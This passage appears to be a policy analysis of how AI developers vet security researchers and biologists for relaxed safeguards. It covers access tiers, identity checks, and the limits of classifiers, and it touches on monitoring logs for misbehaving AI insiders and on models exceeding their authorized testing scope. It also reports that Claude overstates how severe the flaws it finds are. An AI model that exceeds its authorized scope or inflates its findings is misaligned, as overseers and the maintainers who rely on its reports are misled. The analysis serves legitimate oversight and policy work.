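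Version 3.4 replaces the old test with a broader standard for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Exempted customers use the product, so a strong case would have to cover exemptions. The standard is stricter than the old test in one respect, because it covers the risk that remains after all safeguards, regardless of the number of accounts. Anthropic stated in February that it met this standard. However, Anthropic classes the standard as a recommendation, and expects to keep meeting it but does not guarantee this.

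The strictest requirement that now applies to exemptions is disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must either keep to the safeguards described there or record noteworthy departures from them. Outsiders can therefore learn that the number of exemptions has grown or that monitoring has changed, but it is harder for them to learn whether the vetting is any good. Anthropic withheld part of its February account of access controls, citing public safety. That is a fair reason to hide screening details from people who might try to evade the process, but it leaves the public with only Anthropic's opinion of how well the process works.

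The RSP has no provision specific to cyber exemptions. The table in version 3.4 has rows for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The CVP's terms are therefore a better guide to these exemptions than the RSP.

The RSP is a voluntary policy, and Anthropic does not present it as a statement of its legal duties. GovAI notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it uses separate documents to address requirements under laws, such as SB 53, that have their own definitions of catastrophic risk. The removal of the trusted-users test from the RSP therefore doesn't determine what any of these laws requires of an exemption.

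### Staff under the current framework

The rewrite also changed how the framework treats Anthropic's employees. In version 2.2, the Deployment Standard covered them as users. In version 3.4, the recommendation on known chemical and biological weapons refers to harm through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. An internal tool without classifiers is not obviously a product surface, and an employee who misuses one has not stolen weights. Read literally, the recommendation does not cover that employee, although Anthropic's general promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections might still apply.

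Anthropic explicitly mentions insiders only at a higher threshold, which it calls automated R&D. A company reaches this threshold when AI could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or when AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces." Anthropic thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, along with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop employees and contractors, including the chief executive, from getting around it.

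This standard is in some ways more demanding than anything in the 2025 criterion about customers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it considered the threshold met, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. By Anthropic's own assessment, then, the recommendation about insiders now applies to it.

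It remains a recommendation. Anthropic's plan for this threshold is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, human or AI. This search might reveal an employee misusing an unrestricted model, but the plan does not require the company to vet that employee first or to show that the logs protect as well as a classifier would.

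Anthropic has since described some narrower steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After security incidents in test environments run by other organizations, it asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. It is also building controls to keep its own employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations." These controls address carelessness rather than malice, which is the subject of the recommendation in version 3.4.

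## How applicants are vetted

In 2025 Anthropic described its vetting of exempted customers in two sentences. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had published their application forms and entry requirements. Outsiders can now see most of what the companies ask for, but much less of how they weigh the answers. Reviewers look at the applicant's identity, the organization behind the application, the purpose of the work and, for the stronger cyber tiers, professional standing. In biology, OpenAI also asks how the institution guards against threats from its own staff.

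A developer can check some of what an applicant provides, such as a passport or an entry in a company register. It mostly has to trust the applicant on the rest, such as a promise that somebody will authorize every security test in advance.

### Identity

Anthropic's rules for the CVP, last updated on October 6, 2026 and still posted on December 2, separate individuals from organizations. Individuals include independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to affected companies. Each needs a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and a phone with a camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic presumably compares the selfie with the ID so that nobody can apply with just a stolen passport scan.

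OpenAI does much the same for individuals who apply to TAC. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, the kind banks run before opening an account. Applicants must be at least 18 and must finish securing their accounts before the identity check can start. For companies, OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of its August 2026 application form, ends with an ID check on the person submitting it and a request for basic business information.

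An ID check attaches a real name to the account, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another email address and gives investigators a name to start from. It proves very little about the applicant's intentions.

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two cyber tiers. It apologized and told those users to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who would otherwise have been refused.

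### The organization and its purpose

An organization applying to the CVP gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An owner or administrator of its account must submit the application, using an email address at the company's domain if it has one. OpenAI lets any user start an application for a business, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. These rules stop an employee from enrolling a company without its knowledge.

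A registration number shows only that a company exists, and almost anyone can register one, so reviewers also need to know what the company does. Anthropic asks for a description of the team's security work and of how it will use Claude. OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities and the defensive tasks it wants help with. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Because that last factor concerns benefit, two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers if one of them maintains software that millions of people rely on. OpenAI also tells customers that no contract guarantees access.

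Reviewers can compare an applicant's stated purpose with what the organization publicly does. If they approve the application, staff who monitor the account can later compare the stated purpose with what the customer asks the model.

OpenAI also makes applicants' answers contractually binding. Under the August 2026 terms, a company warrants that everything in its TAC application is true and promises to report material changes. A false statement counts as a material breach. If someone uses the company's approved credentials in violation of the terms and this harms a third party, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. An established business has good reason to take these terms seriously, but a front company with no assets has very little. OpenAI wrote in the version of its *Request Daybreak Access* form posted in late November that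 its identity and use-case questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

### Professional standing in security work

Applicants for Defense Access, the lowest CVP tier, go through the checks above, attest to some account-security measures and accept the terms. Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional standing, because it covers writing exploits and attacking live systems with permission. (A red team attacks an organization's systems, with its consent, to find weak points.) Anthropic asks different kinds of applicants for different evidence, and warns that supplying it doesn't guarantee approval.

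| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence Anthropic asks for, as of October 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, lead and rough headcount; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either certified team members, published work or a redacted test report |
| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
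| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted work agreement, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
| Government red team | The team's name, lead and rough headcount; the same confirmation about advance approval; and either certified team members, published work or a redacted test report |

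CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a CVE credit names whoever found one. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. A company can prove that it has a security program by showing the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current certificate or audit report under a recognized standard, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, but they must also show that they are listed in the sector's registry.

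Some of these proofs are more informative than others. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find flaws, and usually that it reported one instead of keeping it, so it is some evidence of good faith as well as skill. But a criminal group with competent researchers could earn one, and testing firms need only a single recent credit to meet their requirement. The proofs required of smaller firms are arguably better evidence of honest business, because they include signs that real clients authorized real tests. They may also be easier to forge, since a redacted agreement can hide the names of the people a reviewer would want to call.

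Anthropic tells applicants that it prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification body's directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the organization or person under review.

Anthropic vets the organization and the person applying on its behalf, and leaves the employer to vet everyone else. Organizations that apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, the highest tier, must attest that they carry out background checks. After approval, an administrator can add people from the team named in the application without a new application, up to 75 in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. Defense Access has no default limit for organizations. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application.

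Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay one another. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth, with the US government taking part. It made an exception for the members of Project Glasswing, whom it had selected before the three tiers existed. Under an earlier October version of the program's rules, Anthropic would move them into the Specialized tier without asking them to qualify again for current models.

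As of early December, Anthropic aimed to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although heavy demand was slowing Red Team decisions. It had no target for Specialized Access. Earlier in the autumn, it had promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days for the whole program. Two days leaves little time to investigate an applicant, so reviewers for Defense Access, the lowest tier, probably rely almost entirely on the documents. A company waiting for a higher tier gets a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies.

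Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI gives some individuals another attempt at verification, but if that fails, its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has reason to withhold these details, since an impostor could use them to prepare a better application, but an honest applicant with a misspelled name or an out-of-date document also has to guess what went wrong.

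### Governance of research institutions

Biological programs mainly vet the institution. To apply for OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, institutions needed an existing service agreement and had to request an application from an OpenAI account representative. OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. By late 2026, OpenAI was running two newer procedures, one for biology work on its general-purpose models and another for GPT-Rosalind.

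OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must be consistent with their institution's mission. For example, a vaccine institute should easily meet the mission requirement when asking for help with vaccine design, but a marketing agency would have to explain the same request.

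The contract that comes with the application contains three statements an institution can make about its governance. The first is that it has misconduct policies and ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous whistleblower channel. The second is that it has basic controls on insider risk, the danger from its own people. OpenAI's examples are periodic access reviews, dividing powerful roles between several people, and background checks where appropriate. The third is that a named person is responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the program. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access.

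These questions address the risk that a trusted scientist turns to harmful work, which Anthropic's 2025 controls handled poorly. OpenAI sees only the conversations, but colleagues see what the scientist orders, what is in the freezer and who stays late. They are more likely to speak up if they know whom to tell. Naming one responsible person also helps with a common problem in large institutions, where everyone assumes that another department is keeping watch.

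At least at first, OpenAI relies on what institutions say about themselves. Applicants tick the statements that apply to them, and the form doesn't explain what happens if they leave one blank. A university could truthfully say it has an excellent reporting policy even if nobody uses it. OpenAI reserves the right to request documents before approval and throughout the access period, and how reliable the statements are probably depends on how often it does so.

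For the stronger biological model, OpenAI's *Request access* lists similar requirements on misconduct and insider risk, and again calls for one person accountable for safety. The research must be legitimate and have a "clear public benefit," for example in public health or biodefense. Institutions must limit access to people with a defined, approved need and remove it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the application undergoes a government ID check.

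Anthropic has published much less about admission to the LSVP. In September 2026, it announced that it had developed the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants. At the time, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at all. That announcement and Anthropic's later invitation to apply both mention vetting, but neither lists criteria like OpenAI's or specifies what applicants must prove.

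Anthropic verified some scientists without lifting its restrictions on biology for them. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for research groups. To qualify, a person had to head a laboratory, or hold an equivalent position, at an academic or nonprofit research institution, and could then add the lab's other researchers. Those in biology and chemistry were still limited to Anthropic's Opus models for their research. The verified head of a virology laboratory could therefore receive a free subscription and still have her questions about viruses blocked on Anthropic's best generally available model.

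### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for biology, mainly for online tools that design proteins and genomes. Screening software can recognize a sequence that resembles a known pathogen, but it can't reliably tell whether a new protein would be toxic or a new virus infectious. The paper therefore argues that the company running the tool should ask whether it trusts the user. Banks similarly check customers' identities and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering.

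In one proposed scheme, a researcher applies through her own institution, which confirms her identity, her job and her intended use of the tool, then vouches for her. The company running the tool keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts. In choosing them, it might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money that comes with oversight, and has a clean record. The company would demand more of institutions for riskier tools, so a small protein model could be open to many of them and a model that designs whole genomes only to a few.

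The company would turn away anyone on the US government's lists of sanctioned persons, terrorist organizations and restricted trading partners, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws, regardless of who vouched for them. Feldman and colleagues prefer such lists to judgments of character because the lists are objective, though they catch only people a government has already identified.

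Two further layers of the scheme check the tool's outputs and the user's behavior over time against the purpose she declared. A researcher working on influenza vaccines might generate sequences that look like parts of a virus. The system would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit her project. If someone who had claimed to study mitochondria produced the same sequences, the reviewer would examine them more closely. If an institution repeatedly vouched for bad users, everyone who works there could lose access.

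*Know Your Scientist* proposes a vetting system but reports no tests of it. Nobody has measured how many impostors such a system would stop, how many honest researchers it would delay or how carefully universities would check the people they vouch for. Feldman and colleagues argue that the burden would be tolerable because scientists already seek approval for grants and laboratory work, and banks check everyone while still processing huge numbers of payments. These examples support the claim that checks can work at scale, but they do not show how many criminals the banks catch, which matters in deciding whether to copy them.

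They also cite the Federal Select Agent Program, the US system for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories decide which of their staff may handle the materials, but the Department of Justice first carries out a security risk assessment on each person. The program is an awkward precedent for the voluntary version of the scheme, which has no equivalent government check on individuals. The researchers do suggest federal vetting for the riskiest tools, but concede that this would be their hardest option to carry out.

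They also concede that a well-funded government could create a front institution to vouch for its own people, and that a real employee could misuse a tool slowly and carefully enough to avoid notice. The first layer would be most effective against lone outsiders. OpenAI's biology terms have much the same strengths and weaknesses, since they also depend on an honest, attentive institution.

### Who is refused or treated with caution

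In the October version of its CVP rules, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organization down. The organization's main business might fall outside defense, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it is. The list also included the risk of diversion, in which the capabilities end up with someone Anthropic never approved, and the risk that somebody could compel the organization to give up its access. A security firm in a country whose government can order companies to cooperate might therefore be turned down even if it had done nothing wrong. Anthropic had removed the list from the page by December 2, but it may still weigh these factors.

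The same list included organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic wrote that it takes "a more cautious approach" to them because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to another use. These organizations aren't banned, and a government team that tests its own systems has its own requirements.

OpenAI sends governments through a separate procedure. Companies applying for Daybreak must declare whether they are working on a government's behalf. The August 2026 terms limited government access to lawful defensive work for an approved mission and prohibited offensive operations. Military contractors could use Daybreak only for that mission, not for their own corporate security. OpenAI's terms also forbid helping sanctioned entities, and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

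Both companies limit what people without an organization can get. Individuals can apply for Defense Access but not the two higher CVP tiers, and for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, although OpenAI notes that some individuals may hold Red as an exception. Both of OpenAI's newer biological programs are for organizations. An independent researcher with ten years of published exploits therefore can't apply under her own name for the CVP tier that covers exploit development, while a new hire on a bank's red team can get it from an administrator. If the researcher registered a company and it received a CVE credit, the company would meet the evidence requirement for testing firms, which suggests that the rule tests paperwork at least as much as trustworthiness.

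*Know Your Researcher Bio*, a paper from a hackathon run by the AI safety organization Apart Research, argues that when every service vets people separately, biology researchers have to disclose the same file again and again, and that the burden falls hardest on those who are independent, have unusual careers or lack money. Researchers at a large university have a compliance office to fill in the forms. The paper proposes that a human reviewer decide once and issue a signed digital credential, which other services could check without seeing the file. This would save honest people much repetition, but it wouldn't help anyone the reviewer rejected, and one mistaken approval could give someone access to several services at once.

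Developers say they exclude people only as far as necessary. Anthropic said it aims to get cyber capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can," and its lowest tier is open to individuals on any paid plan. Applicants it rejects can still use its ordinary models. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for their conduct. They would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems hard on a researcher who lacks a sponsor only because she knows nobody at a university.

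Requiring someone to vouch for applicants is easier to justify in biology than in security. Most biological designs are of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory, so a biologist who seriously needs the strongest tools usually has an employer or collaborator who could vouch for her. Security researchers can do valuable work alone with a laptop, which the companies evidently recognize, since they open their lower tiers to bug bounty hunters.

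### How many honest applicants a check turns away

Even a good check can refuse many honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply to a program and 10 of them are malicious. If reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones, they will stop nine malicious applicants, admit one, and turn away about 500 honest people.

The check reduced the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those approved. But only nine of the roughly 509 people refused, less than 2%, meant harm, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is malicious. Feldman and colleagues want companies to share lists of users who lost access for misuse, and these figures are a good reason to leave rejected applicants off those lists.

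The number of honest people refused for each malicious applicant caught depends heavily on how rare malicious applicants are. If only one of the 10,000 were malicious, the same reviewers would still refuse about 500 honest people but stop only 0.9 malicious ones on average, so the ratio would rise from about 55 to about 555. This calculation leaves out people who would have applied if nobody checked, and a visible ID check may well deter more attackers than it catches.

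Letting refused applicants reapply admits more honest people but also more malicious ones. If everyone refused tried once more, and the second decision were independent of the first, only about 25 honest applicants would remain shut out, while the expected number of malicious entrants would rise from one to 1.9. That looks like a good trade for a low-risk tier, but real decisions are not independent. An honest freelancer who lacks the right certificate will fail again for the same reason, and an impostor may return with a better forgery.

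How many errors are acceptable also depends on what the program unlocks. A malicious person with relaxed safeguards for malware analysis is a much smaller problem than one with unrestricted help on pathogens, so a two-day review may be adequate for malware analysis but reckless for pathogen work. The example also counts each application as one person, but if Anthropic approved one front company for Red Team Access, as many as 75 people could gain access.

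## What approved security professionals may do

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort security work into levels and allow more of it at the higher ones, so approval doesn't permit every kind of attack. At every level, users may attack only systems that they own or have permission to test.

### The three CVP tiers

Before October 2026, the CVP had a single level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September 2 email, told a customer that the company would stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's consent to find its weak points. The new tiers roughly separate people who study attacks from people who carry them out. The table gives the terms Anthropic had posted as of December 2.

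| Tier | Work it opens | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, and vulnerability triage and validation | Security teams, other staff who regularly do security work, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, imitating known attackers, and developing exploits and other offensive tools | Testing firms and in-house red teams |
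| Specialized Access | Penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, and research into "the highest-severity techniques" | Teams that test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers |

Detection engineering means writing the rules that alert a company to an intrusion, and triage means deciding which reported flaws are real and urgent. Anthropic advises customers to give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give most employees no exemption. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for the top tier, because its security staff mostly need the same help as a bank's.

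In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule catches only users who state their intent. A few of the other prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Companies sometimes pay a tester to overload their own website, for example, but Anthropic's list has no exception for consent. Under the ban on physical damage, a team in the top tier could look for a way into a power grid's controls but couldn't damage a transformer to prove that an attack would work.

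Anthropic's list has changed since the summer. Cycode, a security company in the program, described an earlier version in which Anthropic would not adjust its blocks on mass data theft or ransomware. Neither appears on the December list, but its entries on extortion and mass destruction cover most ransomware, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so both are probably still prohibited.

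### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI has a standard level for everyone and two levels that require approval, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At the standard level, OpenAI expects its models to help with secure code review, patching and threat modeling, which means working out how someone might attack a system. Daybreak Blue adds malware analysis, incident response, detection engineering and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, which OpenAI listed in November as penetration testing, red teaming, controlled vulnerability research, and validating or developing exploits.

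Red allows much more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the external filters, but the model itself kept refusing. OpenAI chose requests that belong in Red, so the test shows where the company sets the limit on Blue but doesn't measure how useful Blue is for analyzing malware.

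OpenAI also restricts Blue users' access to its newer models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it planned to offer the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and later to Blue customers. By November 30, Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only if their organization also had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers but allows different work in each.

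### OpenAI's rules of use

The detailed contract terms for TAC appear in the Telugu edition of OpenAI's August 2026 application form, which has the main contract in English. A customer may use TAC only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes," and only through its own personnel. The contract bans "Cyber Abuse," which it defines with a list of techniques, including exploitation, credential theft, malware, social engineering, evasion and lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others).

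On its own, that list would ban most red-team work. But an exception allows authorized testing, research and malware analysis, provided the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization or give actionable help to abusers. The last condition is awkward for anyone who writes exploits, because a working exploit would also help an abuser.

By late November, OpenAI was using a shorter definition of cyber abuse, which covered compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system, including through dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization or "in excess of granted authorization." This definition is clearer because it makes permission the main test instead of technique. It also covers a tester who has a contract for one server but moves on to the one next to it.

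Government users have narrower terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported a plan, published on April 30, to offer TAC to governments "at every level," for work ranging from national security to benefits delivery. The government clause in the August contract bans offensive operations, phishing, data exfiltration, sabotage, and deploying or improving malware. It doesn't repeat the exception for authorized testing, so a city that wants to send its staff fake phishing emails, a common exercise, would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

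It isn't entirely clear which of these terms apply under the Daybreak name. OpenAI describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber program, so the August contract presumably still binds customers who accepted it, unless OpenAI has replaced it. The November rules are the safer guide for new applicants. Both sets of terms share the central rule that customers may not attack systems they have no permission to test.

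### One task across the tiers

An electricity company might want to know whether an intruder could get from its billing website to the equipment that controls the grid. Testing this becomes more dangerous at each step.

| Step | Anthropic, December 2, 2026 | OpenAI, November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws in the website's source code | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Decide which flaws are real, and check the patches | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
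| Write a working exploit and attack the live website | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Attack the systems that control the grid | Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |

The boundary between the second and third steps is blurry. To confirm that a flaw is real, an engineer often has to trigger it, and a short program that crashes the website is already part of an exploit. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in its lowest tier and exploit development in the middle one, but its descriptions don't define where one ends and the other begins. OpenAI puts exploit validation in Red, but in its May demonstration GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit for the React flaw with ordinary TAC approval. The line may therefore depend on the flaw and the model as well as the named task.

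The two programs differ most in how they handle tests of power grids. Anthropic applies more scrutiny to such targets and involves the US government before it lets a team attack them. OpenAI's published levels don't distinguish between targets. Its extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber depends on the model's strength, regardless of whether the customer plans to test a grid or a shopping site. Anthropic's approach seems better matched to the possible harm, though it relies on the team attacking only the targets it declared.

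### Why a classifier can't see authorization

An attack can be a paid test or a crime, depending on who owns the target and what the owner agreed to, and users often leave out both facts when they send a request to the model.

In an example from its August announcement, OpenAI asked several models for a macOS tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome browser cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue. The prompt did not mention a machine, an owner or permission. A red team could use the tool to show what an intruder might steal from an employee's laptop, but a thief could also use it unchanged to take over strangers' accounts.

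Vetting only partly solves this. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon for the same work. By then Anthropic knew who the researcher was, but it still didn't know who owned the next system the researcher would test.

A developer could ask customers to prove that they control a website before a model attacks it. This would help a company that tests its own site, but testing firms attack their clients' systems. Bug bounty programs invite strangers to test only some of a company's systems. Permission may also expire or exclude certain techniques. The classifier has no access to the contract that contains these details unless the user pastes it in, and a dishonest user can paste in a fake.

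The developers instead collect mostly evidence about the applicant. A bank's red team, for example, could promise Anthropic that someone approves each test in advance without telling Anthropic which server it will attack. OpenAI's signatories vouch for their application, which doesn't cover any particular target. For individual tests, both companies therefore rely largely on the customer's word, backed by contract terms and later monitoring.

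Even approved users may have to describe the engagement before they get help, because OpenAI warns that it may block a request that looks offensive or "too ambiguous to safely complete."

When the model itself carries out the attack, it may also go beyond the permitted systems. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits with technical permissions. It also trained a model to respect such limits, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as "staying within the scope that researchers set." These measures protect an honest tester from a model that exceeds its instructions, but they don't stop a customer from listing someone else's server as authorized.

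### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic avoided many of these problems by choosing the users itself. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a group of organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the project was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

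According to the first results, published on May 22 in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

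Outsiders can't check the total, because Anthropic published only examples and totals for its partners. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for up to 90 days so the software's owner can fix it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to being asked to trust the company, and called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The Mozilla figures suggest that it does, though the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of effort. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, but attacking networks is a different skill from finding flaws in code.

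Anthropic has published much more about its own search of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of reports and patches as of May 22, and Anthropic (2026) updated its public count on November 2.

| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
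| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic may be undercounting patches. The November counts also include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

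By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

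Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records didn't match. Around the start of September, its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. He doubted the high rate of genuine findings too, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because fixes take time and the withdrawn and duplicate entries made up about 9% of the ledger, roughly what a 91% success rate would produce.

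The main obstacle to patching was human labor. In May, Anthropic said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Customers of Claude Security did much better, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

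### Does restricting access delay defenders?

Many of the people who could use these models to fix their own software can't get the strongest ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage among security firms. A hospital waiting for approval might face attackers who already have nearly the same abilities the models would give it. Defenders inside the programs also lose time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

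OpenAI has argued most openly for wider access. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported the company's view that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. In April, OpenAI was extending TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its August announcement quoted the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, and the company profits from wide access. It also vets its users and gives its strongest models to fewer of them, so its disagreement with Anthropic is about how many people to admit.

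Anthropic replied in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Releasing it would make attacks much cheaper for almost anyone. This is made worse because flaws take longer to fix than to find. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to patch it and then get every user to install the update. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, having more people search for flaws won't speed up the fixes much.

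The Glasswing figures support parts of both arguments. The backlog in open-source projects suggests that finding more flaws there would bring little quick benefit. But the Claude Security figures suggest that access helps a good deal when it goes to people who can change the code themselves, and there are far more of those than 50 partners. Delay also carries risk. Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were probably finding some of the same bugs, and attackers could find them too.

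Neither set of figures shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Attacks might have risen sharply, or defenders might have patched thousands more flaws in their own products.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would weaken the case for restricting closed ones. Their developers can't vet users or suspend accounts, and someone with the right skills can train away the refusals. If an open-weight model can already do a task, preventing an honest tester from using a closed model for it does little to stop criminals. The tester could also download the open-weight model, though a small company may lack the hardware or expertise to run it. Restriction is still useful for tasks that the closed model does better.

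Anthropic's argument for a head start assumes that others will catch up. In May it predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and The Decoder thought some probably existed already, citing GPT-5.5 as an example. OpenAI can still decide who uses GPT-5.5 without safeguards, but nobody could control access to an open-weight equivalent. The value of a head start depends on how much defenders fix before it ends. After almost seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them.

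This suggests allowing different tasks at different times. Most defenders should probably get early access to help with finding and fixing flaws, while finished exploits and attacks on power grids justify a longer wait. The tiers already follow that order, but a developer would have to keep moving tasks to lower tiers as open-weight models become able to do them. Anthropic made such a change when it let ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities.

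## What approved biologists and chemists may do

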